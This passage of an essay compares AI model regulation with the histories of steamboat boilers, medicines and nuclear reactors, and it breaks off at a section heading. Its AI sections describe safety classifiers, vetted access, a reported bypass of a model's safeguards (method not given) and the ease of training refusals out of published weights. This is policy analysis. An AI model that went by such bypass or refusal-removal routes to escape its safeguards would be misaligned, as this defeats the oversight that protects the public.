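In April 2026 Anthropic gave an early version, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of organisations that defend important software, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that the company released a public version less than three months after finding no existing safeguards sufficient. That version, Fable 5, came out on 9 June, and the defenders received Mythos 5, which had some of the safeguards removed.

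Fable has several layers of safeguards. Developers first train the model to decline dangerous requests. Because it learns this from examples, it may not recognise a dangerous request in an unfamiliar form. Anthropic therefore also runs classifiers, separate and smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. Requests that a classifier flagged as being about hacking, and most requests about biology and chemistry, went to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user was told. Anthropic said at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company also keeps records for 30 days so that staff can look for misuse spread over many requests.

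An AI model with no single use is hard to regulate because the same question may serve a useful purpose or a dangerous one. An engineer who wants to repair a flaw in a program and a thief who wants to exploit it both have to find it first. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin.

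Because misuse is rare, such a margin blocks many harmless requests. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of them while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It stops 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99 of every 100 blocked requests are harmless. Cutting the wrongful blocks to 0.1% would still leave about ten harmless requests blocked for each harmful one. These numbers are invented, but the same pattern appears with any rare danger. In August, Anthropic reduced Fable's biology blocks by about 85% but continued to bar work such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

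A developer can vet the user instead of judging each question. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes the same arrangement for the newest version. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, and organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. The permissions can be quite specific. In June the company planned to let some biologists use the model with its biology safeguards removed and its hacking safeguards still in place. No earlier technology in this comparison allowed this kind of control. A drug maker cannot sell a pill that treats a disease in one patient but not in another, or change the pill after the patient has taken it home.

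The arrangement resembles medical prescription, in that a trusted person gets access to something dangerous. But states license doctors, while Anthropic decides who qualifies for Mythos, with some involvement from the US government. On 12 June, the government applied export controls to both Mythos and Fable after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals, even those inside the United States, from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality at login, so it shut both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

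Anthropic's own tests found that several weaker models could do what the Amazon researchers had got Fable to do, and it considers the breach minor. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more ordinary programming work. The company expects people to keep finding ways around its safeguards, and says it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can respond in time. Outside testers offered rewards by the company found no universal method in over 1,000 hours of attempts, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial.

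### Models that anyone can download

All of this depends on the model staying on its developer's servers. Some companies publish their models' parameters, or weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy without most of the developer's safeguards.

| Safeguard | On the developer's servers | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Only the developer can change it | Remains, but others can train it away |
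| Classifiers | Check every request | Absent unless the user installs them |
| Verified access | The developer chooses who gets which version | Ends once copies circulate |
| Records of use | Staff can look for patterns of misuse | The developer sees nothing |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | Impossible |

European rules also have trouble covering people who remove a model's refusal training. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model usually becomes responsible as its provider only if the change takes more than a third of the compute used in the original training. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

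Publishing a model lets independent researchers study its internals, lets a hospital keep patient records on its own machines, and protects users from losing access overnight, as Fable's users did in June. For such reasons, the AI Act exempts openly published models from some of its documentation duties, unless they are capable enough to count as a systemic risk. Large models need expensive chips, so a published model does not spread quite as freely as an encryption program that ran on any home computer.

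A developer cannot undo a model's publication, even though its dangerous abilities may be discovered later. One company's restrictions are also less useful once similar abilities are available elsewhere. Anthropic found that other models could spot the same software flaws as Fable, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. American officials faced the same problem with fast computers. The restrictions on Mythos may still be worthwhile as long as no published model can match it, because they give defenders time to repair their software.

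### Is a model more general than a computer?

In principle, nothing is more general than an ordinary computer, and AI models themselves run on computers. AI models differ from ordinary computers in how people specify a new use. To create a payroll program, someone who understood both payroll and programming had to spend weeks or months writing out the steps. The result was a product with a particular function, and regulators could treat it as one. The FDA, for example, regulates some software that helps diagnose disease, but not the laptop it runs on.

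A person can often put an AI model to a new use by describing the task in a sentence, whereas a conventional computer needs a payroll program to do payroll. This creates no separate product for a regulator to inspect, and the developer may not have known that the model could do the task. For example, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on predicting how genetic changes affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The model beat specialised models built for work on proteins, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for this task.

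Models can also write the programs. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, a job the company expected to take a team more than two months.

Unlike a payroll program, a model may give different answers to the same input, so businesses still surround models with ordinary software and checks. Eloundou and colleagues estimated in 2023 that most of the tasks a language model could speed up needed additional software of this kind. The need for human programmers to write that software has since fallen.

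AI makes it much easier to switch a computer from one use to another, which matters more to a regulator than the fact that it does not extend the range of things a computer can do. A criminal who wanted unusual software once had to learn to write it or find a programmer willing to help, and programmers can refuse or go to the police. A model does that programmer's work instead. If it runs on the developer's servers, the developer can at least see the request and refuse it, which the makers of personal computers never could. If the criminal runs a downloaded model, no programmer or developer can see the request or refuse it.

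## Boilers and medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Regulators who cannot list a product's uses may still be able to judge its safety if somebody understands how it works. People ran steam boilers and took medicines for generations before anyone could properly explain them, which counts against Dario Amodei's view that AI's opacity has essentially no precedent. Boiler makers knew roughly how a boiler drove an engine, but not why it sometimes exploded. Drug makers often knew that a drug worked but had no idea why.

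### Steam before the science of heat

Thomas Newcomen built his first steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of a mine. The French engineer Sadi Carnot did not publish a general theory of how heat produces work until 1824, and physicists worked out the main laws of thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, around 1850. By then, engineers had greatly improved the steam engine, mostly by trial and error.

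James Watt's engines used steam at only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch because he thought higher pressures were too dangerous. After his patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in America and Richard Trevithick in England soon brought out high-pressure engines. These were light and powerful, which suited steamboats pushing against strong currents in the shallow water of the Mississippi and Ohio rivers. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson tells this history in a paper comparing boilers with software, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). She writes that engineers soon learned a great deal about how steam behaved inside the engine, but little about the boiler that supplied it.

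One thing boiler makers lacked was reliable knowledge of their metal. The stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler is

stress = p × r / t

where p is the steam pressure, r the boiler's radius and t the thickness of the wall. A typical river boiler was 42 inches across, with walls of quarter-inch iron. At 110 psi the stress is 110 × 21 / 0.25, or 9,240 psi. Good wrought iron could bear around 50,000 psi, but a seam with one row of rivets had little more than half the strength of the plate, so a new boiler was about three times as strong as it needed to be. At 200 psi it was less than twice as strong, and some boats exceeded even that by the mid-1850s, according to Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*. The arithmetic is easy, but boiler makers had few trustworthy figures for the strength of iron, particularly hot iron, and some suppliers put false quality stamps on bad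 plates.

Corrosion raised the stress on a boiler's wall over time. If rust removes a sixteenth of an inch from a quarter-inch wall, the stress rises by a third, and the damage is often on the inside, where nobody can see it. Mud from the river also settled on the metal and kept the water from cooling it.

Low water was probably the most dangerous problem. Hot gases from the fire passed through flues, which were large tubes running through the boiler, and the water around them kept them from overheating. On a steamboat the water typically stood only an inch above the flues, compared with about 14 inches in a locomotive. The engine drove the pump that refilled the boiler, so when the boat stopped to take on passengers, the pump stopped too, while the fire kept boiling the water away. Once the water no longer covered a flue, the iron could become red hot and lose most of its strength. *Bursting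 Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) points out that this explains why explosions happened overwhelmingly at or near docks.

Steamboat crews knew from experience that explosions tended to follow low water, but they explained it wrongly. Some thought that hot iron split the water into hydrogen and oxygen, which then blew up. Others blamed electricity, or believed that fresh water hitting hot metal turned to steam too suddenly for any valve to release it. Boilers had safety valves, and some had plugs of soft metal supposed to melt when the boiler overheated. Crews often disabled the valves to get more power, sometimes because without it the boat might hit the rocks.

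### What the Franklin Institute found

The US Commissioner of Patents counted 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848, which killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097. Historians' later estimates of the deaths range from 2,221 to 3,270. The death tolls of even the worst single accidents are disputed. The *Moselle* explosion near Cincinnati in April 1838 killed 81 people according to White's *Blood and Steam* (2019) and 151 according to Langlois and colleagues. The passenger and survivor numbers in Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* imply more than 180 deaths.

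In 1830, after a boiler explosion near Memphis killed about 60 people, the Treasury offered money to the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts that had already begun to study such explosions. The Institute estimated that its experiments would cost about $1,500. Historians generally regard the Treasury's money as the first federal grant for scientific research.

The experimenters, led by the physicist Alexander Dallas Bache, built a small glass boiler to watch the water, and a larger iron one. When they injected water into a boiler full of very hot, dry steam, the pressure fell further the more water they added, the opposite of what the flash theory predicted. They also found that the water did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen. In a quarry outside the city, they raised the pressure in test boilers slowly until the boilers burst. The explosions were as violent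 as any on the rivers, which showed that an explosion did not require a sudden surge in pressure. Their tests of the soft-metal plugs showed that steam pressure squeezed out some of the ingredients, so the plugs no longer melted at the intended temperature. The chemist Walter Johnson built a machine to pull apart samples of iron and copper at different temperatures and measure how strong boiler metal was when hot.

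The Institute reported to Congress in 1836 and 1837. It had ruled out several wrong theories of boilers and given designers numbers to work with, though it did not have a complete theory. Few of the people who ran boilers heard about this work. The Institute printed only 500 copies of the explosion report, apart from instalments in its journal, and the findings did not circulate widely until the Patent Office reprinted long extracts in an edition of 10,000 in 1849. In December 1850 a boy offered the engineer of the steamboat *Knoxville* a pamphlet on explosions. The engineer replied that he understood his business, and the *Knoxville*'s boilers exploded that day. The story comes from a captain who was keen to promote the pamphlet's author, so it may be embellished.

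### A weak law and a strong one

The *Moselle* disaster pushed Congress into passing the first federal safety law, the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, in July 1838. It required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months. But the inspector only had to give an opinion on whether the boiler was "sound and fit for use", and the law did not prescribe any test. The owner requested the inspection and paid the $5 fee, which was the inspector's only income from the job. The law also made an explosion sufficient evidence of negligence unless the owner could prove otherwise, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

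Opponents of stricter rules argued, in the Senate Committee on Commerce's 1840 summary, that owners would not neglect safety because an explosion would cost them too, and that crews had their own lives at stake. This argument overlooks that owners and crews might not know what caused explosions. Someone who believed that electricity caused them could be very careful and still let the water run low.

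In August 1852 the U.S. Congress passed a much more detailed law for steamers carrying passengers. Once a year, government inspectors had to fill each boiler with cold water and raise the pressure to one and a half times the working limit. For a new 42-inch boiler of quarter-inch iron, the limit was 110 psi and the test pressure was 165 psi. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler leaks or cracks under test instead of exploding. Inspectors could use the test without knowing why boilers failed, because a boiler able to hold 165 psi cold would probably hold 110 psi in service.

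A cold test cannot show what happens when the water runs low, so the law also required boats to have a water supply that worked whether or not they were moving. An engineer who let the level fall too far faced a $100 fine, or prison if an explosion followed. Inspectors licensed the engineers and could put one safety valve beyond the crew's reach. Manufacturers had to stamp their iron with its quality. Nine supervising inspectors met at least once a year to agree on rules.

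France had relied on a formula since 1828. According to Fressoz, in *Political economy of safety standards*, an official circular of that year set the minimum thickness of a boiler wall as

t = 0.018 d (n − 1) + 3

with the thickness t in millimetres, the diameter d in centimetres and the pressure n in atmospheres. By this formula, the 42-inch American boiler at 110 psi would have needed walls about 17 millimetres thick, whereas the 1852 law accepted about 6. Both governments wrote numbers into law before they fully understood explosions, and the French protected themselves against ignorance by requiring far more metal.

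### Did the rules or the research make steamboats safer?

The historian John Burke described boiler regulation as a success in his 1966 article *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power*. In his account, Americans had trusted the self-interest of boat owners, thousands died, and scientists and an alarmed public eventually persuaded Congress to act. White agrees that alarm mattered but doubts that Americans changed their minds about regulation in general. He thinks they made an exception because boiler explosions were so sudden and gruesome.

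Langlois and colleagues objected that Burke had counted deaths without accounting for how far people traveled. They estimated the miles passengers and crew traveled on the western rivers each year and found that explosions per mile had been falling long before 1852. The following totals group their yearly figures.

| Years | Travel (billion person-miles) | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
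|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–38 | 3.0 | 63 | 735 | 21 | 246 |
| 1839–45 | 5.9 | 61 | 450 | 10 | 77 |
| 1846–52 | 11.0 | 90 | 1,107 | 8 | 101 |
| 1853–60 | 20.8 | 47 | 578 | 2.3 | 28 |

Langlois and colleagues argue that the explosion rate more than halved before the 1852 law. They found no statistically significant effect of the 1838 law, so better boilers and more experienced crews probably explain the early improvement. Around 1850, for instance, many boats added a separate pump that could refill the boiler while the engine was idle. But the death rate rose by about 30% between 1839–45 and 1846–52. Boats were carrying more people, so the average explosion killed 12 instead of 7, and the public had good reason to think that steamboats were becoming deadlier.

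The 1852 law made a large difference even on Langlois and colleagues' own figures. After allowing for the general trend, the age of the boats and crowding, they found about 65% fewer explosions per mile once the law was in force. They also projected the explosion rate if the earlier trend had continued. Multiplying that rate by the traffic of 1853 to 1860 gives about 130 explosions, compared with the 47 that happened. Their projected rate for 1860 is still higher than the actual rate in 1853, so the law seems to have achieved at once what would otherwise have taken more than seven years.

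They nevertheless suggest that the government may have done more for safety by funding research and spreading the results than by making rules. This is possible, but they had no measure of research to test it with. They checked whether safety improved abruptly in 1850, soon after the Patent Office's report came out, and found no significant change, but knowledge usually spreads gradually, so it might still have helped. The cold-water test, which they consider the most important part of the law, owed little to the research. In 1817, long before the Institute's experiments, a Philadelphia committee had recommended testing boilers in much the same way as gun barrels.

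One device that came out of the research failed. Cadwallader Evans, Oliver's son, had developed a "safety guard" that used a soft alloy to warn of overheating, much as Bache had proposed. The Treasury had it installed on hundreds of steamboats by 1855, but Bernhardt writes that it apparently did not work well. Engineers called it a "humbug", and their resistance ended its use by the early 1860s. The crude pressure test outlasted it, though the research still helped by discrediting false theories.

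Inspection did not prevent the worst disaster. In April 1865 the boilers of the *Sultana*, a grossly overloaded steamboat that had passed inspection that month, exploded and killed more than 1,100 people. Nor did the 1852 law cover factories or railways. In 1905, Leveson reports, boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain, which by then enforced high standards, and 383 in the United States. Insurance companies had begun to inspect the boilers they covered, and in 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its first boiler code, which states and cities then adopted. Its basic calculation is

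p = S × E × t / (F × r)

where S is the strength of the metal, E the strength of the seam as a fraction of the plate's, and F a safety factor, usually 5 for a new boiler. For the quarter-inch river boiler, with S at 50,000 psi and E at 0.56, this gives about 67 psi, compared with the 110 that Congress had allowed. Engineers by then had decades of accident records and tests to draw on. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from ignorance* (2022) describes the progress as largely empirical for many decades, with designers and operators learning from their own accidents and other people's.

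### Medicines without a known mechanism

A drug's mechanism of action is the biochemical process by which it produces its effect. Researchers design some drugs to act on a chosen target, but they discovered several important psychiatric drugs by chance. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still disagree about exactly how these drugs remove consciousness.

Regulators still approve medicines that nobody can fully explain. Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA between 2013 and 2023*, classed the mechanism as unclear for 49 of 583 new medicines approved in the United States (8%) and 12 of 424 in the European Union (3%). Of the 49 American cases, 32 were medicines that only the United States approved.

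These figures may understate how much was unknown, because some of Lau and Seifert's other categories, such as "antibody" and "vaccine", describe what a product is, not how it helps the patient. A medicine could be put in one of these categories even if nobody knew why blocking its target relieved the disease. Lau and Seifert also counted products that do not treat anything, such as dyes for medical scans.

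Aspirin shows how hard it can be to say when scientists have explained a drug. A chemist at the German company Bayer made it in a pure form in 1897. In 1971 the British pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain, fever and inflammation, and he shared a Nobel Prize for this work in 1982. In 1995 researchers added a detailed picture of how aspirin blocks the enzyme that makes prostaglandins. The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, who uses aspirin as an example of a drug that people relied on without understanding, dates the explanation to 1995. Dating it to Vane's discovery instead shortens the wait from 98 years to 74, which is still long enough to support Zittrain's general point.

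The explanation proved useful. Prostaglandins also protect the stomach lining, which is why aspirin can cause bleeding there. A related substance makes blood clot, and the blood cells that produce it cannot replace the enzyme that aspirin disables. A small daily dose can therefore reduce clotting with little effect elsewhere, and trials in the 1980s confirmed that aspirin prevents deaths after a heart attack. In the same decade, however, American officials linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. They found the link by comparing sick children with healthy ones, more than 80 years after aspirin went on sale, and the reason for the link is still not fully clear.

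Thalidomide caused harm long before anyone could explain how. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. By the time doctors connected it with birth defects and the company withdrew it in November 1961, it had harmed about 10,000 children, many of whom had severely shortened arms or legs. Japanese researchers did not identify the protein that thalidomide acts on, cereblon, until 2010. Cereblon helps cells mark unwanted proteins for destruction. In 2018 two teams found that thalidomide makes cereblon mark the wrong ones, including a protein that embryos need to form limbs.

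Tests on mice and rats had shown little sign of this danger. Scientists later traced part of the reason to small differences between the human and rodent versions of the proteins involved. If they had known the mechanism in 1957, they could have predicted that rodents were the wrong animals to test. But once doctors had noticed the pattern, people could stop the harm without knowing the mechanism.

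### How trials replace understanding

Thalidomide never went on general sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of its safety. The country already had limited pre-market approval under a 1938 law, which Congress passed after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Companies had to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could begin sales if the FDA did not object within a set period.

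The thalidomide scandal created enough support in Congress to pass a stricter drug law in 1962. Companies now had to wait for the FDA to explicitly approve a drug, and had to supply "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that it worked. The effectiveness requirement was a slightly odd response to thalidomide, which did work as a sedative, but it changed medicine. When the FDA applied the new standard to products it had allowed onto the market since 1938, it found that 1,051 of 3,443 were not effective.

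A company can legally sell a drug without knowing how it works, as long as the label says that the mechanism is unknown. The law relies on trials, usually in a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then up to about 3,000. In a randomised trial, researchers use chance to decide which patients get the drug and which get a placebo or an existing treatment. The two groups should then be alike in age, diet, genes and everything else, including factors nobody has thought of. Suppose 150 of 1,000 patients recover with the drug and 100 of 1,000 without it. Luck alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 trials, so the drug almost certainly made the difference, whatever its mechanism.

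Trials also test explanations that sound right. In the 1980s, doctors gave rhythm drugs to heart attack patients because of an incorrect theory, which did more harm than admitting ignorance would have.

Trials are much worse at finding rare harms. Suppose a drug causes a particular injury with probability p in each patient. If the cases are independent, the chance that none of n patients suffers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians put the 95% upper limit at the value of p for which this chance is only 5%:

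(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular injury, the trial rules out only rates above about 1 in 1,000, by what statisticians call the rule of three. An injury that affects 1 patient in 10,000 would not appear in such a trial about 74% of the time. If a million people then took the drug, it would injure about 100 of them. Ruling out that rate would take a trial of 30,000 patients with no injuries. For a common problem like heart attacks, which some patients will have anyway, detecting a small increase can take even more patients. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale.

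The rule also depends on three assumptions. One is that the product stays the same, since a trial of one formula is no evidence about another. Medicines mostly meet this condition, because a molecule does not change and the FDA supervises how companies make it.

The patients in the trial must also resemble the people who will use the drug. Thalidomide posed a high risk to embryos exposed at the critical stage of early pregnancy, but a trial of a million men would not have revealed it. Trial results are also a less reliable guide when doctors prescribe a drug off-label to kinds of patient on whom it was never tested.

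Finally, the cases have to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 patients took pills from only 30 batches, and a manufacturing fault would injure everyone who received pills from a faulty batch. The trial has then tested only 30 independent cases, and by the rule of three it rules out only a fault rate above about 1 in 10. Anyone who proposes to approve AI models the way the FDA approves drugs needs to ask whether models meet these three conditions.

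### Intellectual debt

In 2019 Zittrain gave the name "intellectual debt" to the habit of using something that works and leaving the explanation for later. The term is modeled on "technical debt", which programmers take on when they write quick, untidy code that someone will have to fix. He does not think all intellectual debt is bad. Refusing to use aspirin until its mechanism was explained in 1971 would have caused a lot of needless pain. But he expects machine learning to increase the debt greatly, because it produces useful answers in many fields without giving reasons for them.

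One of his worries is about combinations. If nobody understands how two drugs work, the only way to find out whether they are safe together is to test them together. With 1,000 drugs there are 499,500 pairs, and testing each pair on 3,000 patients would take about 1.5 billion people. Combinations of three would require still more tests. Understanding how the drugs work makes most of these tests unnecessary. Terfenadine, a popular hay fever drug, could cause fatal heart rhythms when people took it with certain antifungal drugs. Pharmacologists found that the antifungals blocked the liver enzyme that breaks terfenadine down. They could then predict trouble with any other drug that blocked the same enzyme, without waiting for deaths from each combination.

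Zittrain expects similar trouble when automated systems act on one another's output. In one of his examples, two Amazon booksellers used programs that set each seller's price based on the other's, and an ordinary used book about flies ended up on sale for more than a million dollars. The sellers could have explained either program in a sentence. Such an interaction would be harder to foresee, and to trace afterwards, between systems that nobody can explain. He also worries that attackers may find inputs that make a system fail in ways nobody would expect from its ordinary test results.

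His other concern is that people will stop looking for explanations. If a system predicts well enough, companies and funders may see little reason to pay for research into why it does. The history of aspirin is somewhat reassuring, because scientists did eventually explain how the drug works, and the explanation helped open up a new use that has saved many lives. But they had plenty of time, since Vane was studying the same molecule that Bayer's chemist had made in 1897. By the time a researcher has spent several years explaining an AI model, its developer will usually have replaced it.

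## Reactors and software that surprised the people who built them

Scientists who can explain every part of a machine may still be unable to predict what the whole machine will do. Physicists understood fission when they built the first large reactors, and programmers can read every instruction in a program, but both groups built things that behaved in ways they had not expected, sometimes killing people.

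### The reactor that shut itself down

The B Reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, was the first full-scale reactor for making plutonium. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Control Room*, people who worked there describe its first run, which began around midnight on 26 September 1944. Power rose as the operators withdrew the control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the chain reaction. Then the power began to fall. The operators pulled the rods all the way out, but by the next evening the reactor had stopped.

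Crawford Greenewalt of DuPont, the chemical company that built the plant, plotted the decline that night and recognised the pattern of radioactive decay. By the next day the physicist John Wheeler had identified the cause. Fission produces iodine-135, half of which turns into xenon-135 in about seven hours, and xenon-135 absorbs neutrons several thousand times as readily as uranium-235 does. Earlier reactors had run at too low a power to produce a noticeable amount of xenon. At Hanford it built up for hours, until it was absorbing too many neutrons for the chain reaction to continue.

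Adding uranium solved the problem, and the reactor had room for it. Enrico Fermi had thought 1,500 fuel tubes sufficient, but DuPont had built 2,004. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, scientists had objected to the larger number and complained of the company's "excessive caution". Physics Today reports that the reactor ran steadily with about 1,950 tubes in use, so a 25% margin over Fermi's figure would have been too small.

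DuPont had some grounds for its decision. A colleague of George Graves, the engineer who pushed for the extra tubes, recalled in another Atomic Heritage Foundation account that the two of them had warned management that the smaller design would probably not reach full power. *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure*, in the Los Alamos Daily Post, reports that Wheeler had also warned that xenon or a similar element might "poison" the reaction. The builders had foreseen this kind of problem but not its size. Spare capacity helped regardless of the cause, much as extra iron helped French boilers.

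### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a new type of hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It yielded 15 megatons, equivalent to 15 million tons of TNT. Its designers had predicted five to six megatons, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014), or six to seven, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* (2020).

The fuel contained lithium, about 40% of it lithium-6. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers expected the rest, lithium-7, to contribute little. But a fast enough neutron splits lithium-7 as well:

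neutron + lithium-7 → tritium + helium-4 + neutron

This reaction made extra tritium and also released a neutron, so the bomb had far more usable fuel than the designers had calculated. Brookings reports that the fallout overexposed an estimated 665 Marshall Islanders to radiation. It also overexposed the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

*CASTLE BRAVO* (2013), an official history, argues that the yield was not a complete surprise. Eleven days before the test, the designers had given the task force an upper limit of about 15 megatons, which they did not expect but thought safety planners should allow for. William Ogle, the scientific commander, kept aircraft far enough away for an even larger explosion, which may have saved their crews. The history also argues that fallout would have reached the inhabited atolls even at the predicted yield. A seven-megaton test that April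 produced a cloud of similar size. The Bravo device also stood on a reef, so the explosion threw up coral fragments that fell back quickly.

Official historians have some interest in making the planners look prepared, but the telegram is good evidence that the planners knew how uncertain the yield was. If the history is right about the fallout, they also misjudged where it would go, so a better understanding of lithium would have corrected the yield forecast without protecting the islanders.

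### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, involved no new physics. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, both as intended, but the valve then stuck open. A light in the control room indicated that the valve had received an electrical command to close, not that it had closed. Cooling water escaped for two hours and 22 minutes, according to BTW Media.

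The operators saw the water level rising in one part of the system and wrongly concluded that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, but the containment building held and little radiation escaped. Reactor engineers knew that fuel gives off a lot of heat even after it stops fissioning, but they did not discover how much of this core had melted until they put cameras inside years later.

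President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. Its *Report Of The President's Commission* concluded that human, institutional and mechanical failures had turned "what should have been a minor incident" into a serious accident. For example, the backup pumps started correctly, but staff had left valves shut on both pipes they fed. A maintenance tag hid one of the lights that would have shown this. A supervisor told the commission that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, so one more would have been hard to notice.

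The commission blamed "people-related problems and not equipment problems", as Physics Today reported, though it did not hold the operators entirely responsible. In her IEEE PSES paper on boilers and software, Leveson puts more of the blame on the design. The plant's computer was hours behind in printing alarms when the operators had minutes to decide. She argues that most of the operators' major errors were recognisable only afterwards.

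### Estimating accidents that have not happened

By the early 1970s, American power reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years in total, without a major accident, so the nuclear industry could not estimate the risk of a meltdown by counting past ones, as insurers do with house fires. The US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, instead calculated the risk from the failure rates of parts.

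The study's main tools included the fault tree. An engineer puts the accident at the top and works down through its possible causes until each branch ends in a failure with a known rate, such as a pump not starting. If two independent failures must both happen, the engineer multiplies their probabilities. If either of two failures is enough, the engineer adds them, which is accurate enough when both probabilities are small. The study put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

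Multiplication makes defence in depth, the use of several separate safety barriers, look extremely effective. Suppose each of two barriers fails once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or once in a million demands. Now suppose that 5% of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a badly trained maintenance crew. The chance of a joint failure becomes

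(0.05 × 0.001) + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

which is about 51 times higher. If the same cause would also disable a third barrier, adding one hardly helps.

| Barriers | Joint failures per million demands, all independent | Joint failures per million demands, 5% from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 51 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 50 |

Engineers can make safety barriers less likely to fail from the same cause by using different kinds. At Hanford, the B Reactor had nine horizontal control rods and 29 vertical safety rods. An earthquake could have bent the channels and kept every rod out, so the builders also installed a system that could flood the vertical channels with boric acid. The acid would probably have ruined the reactor for good, so they later replaced that system with hoppers of small boron balls.

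In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks. The flame set fire to insulation, and the fire burned the cables of several safety systems at once. At Three Mile Island, staff probably shut both backup water pipes during the same test. Rasmussen's study allowed for failures with a shared cause, but in 1978 reviewers led by the physicist Harold Lewis found that it had greatly understated the uncertainty of its estimates. They could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low.

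The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and accidents have melted much of the core in at least five of them, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is one for every 4,000 reactor-years, five times the rate Rasmussen estimated. The comparison is a little unfair, because his team studied only two American reactors and because the three Fukushima meltdowns had a shared cause, a tsunami that knocked out the power for cooling. The fault trees were still useful because they showed that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the danger than the huge pipe break regulators had concentrated on. Four years later, a combination of the two wrecked the reactor at Three Mile Island.

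### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that no amount of care would prevent every accident in a system with both complex interactions and tight coupling. Complex interactions mean that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to work out what is happening. A university has complex interactions but plenty of slack, so mistakes there rarely become disasters. Perrow thought societies should abandon nuclear power stations, which have both properties. He argued that extra safety devices may not help, because each adds more parts that can interact.

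The accident at Three Mile Island was arguably foreseeable. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency water. They found the leak after about 20 minutes, with the reactor at only 9% power. An engineer at the company that made both reactors warned colleagues that the same sequence at full power could damage the core, but the company did not send clear new instructions to other plants in time.

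Well-run organisations have also operated complex, tightly coupled machines for decades with few disasters. Researchers at Berkeley made this case in the 1980s from studies of aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, gives the example of the US Navy, which lost a submarine every three years on average until the *Thresher* sank in 1963. The Navy then set up a safety programme that accepts only verifiable evidence, which excludes calculated probabilities of future accidents. In the next 54 years it lost no submarine certified under the programme, compared with the roughly 18 it would have lost at the old rate.

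Such a large fall in the accident rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that the technology largely determines the danger. Perrow could answer that even a very low accident rate is not zero, and that few companies are as disciplined as the submarine service. His argument is most persuasive for systems where even one accident would be too severe to accept.

### Programs that outrun their programmers

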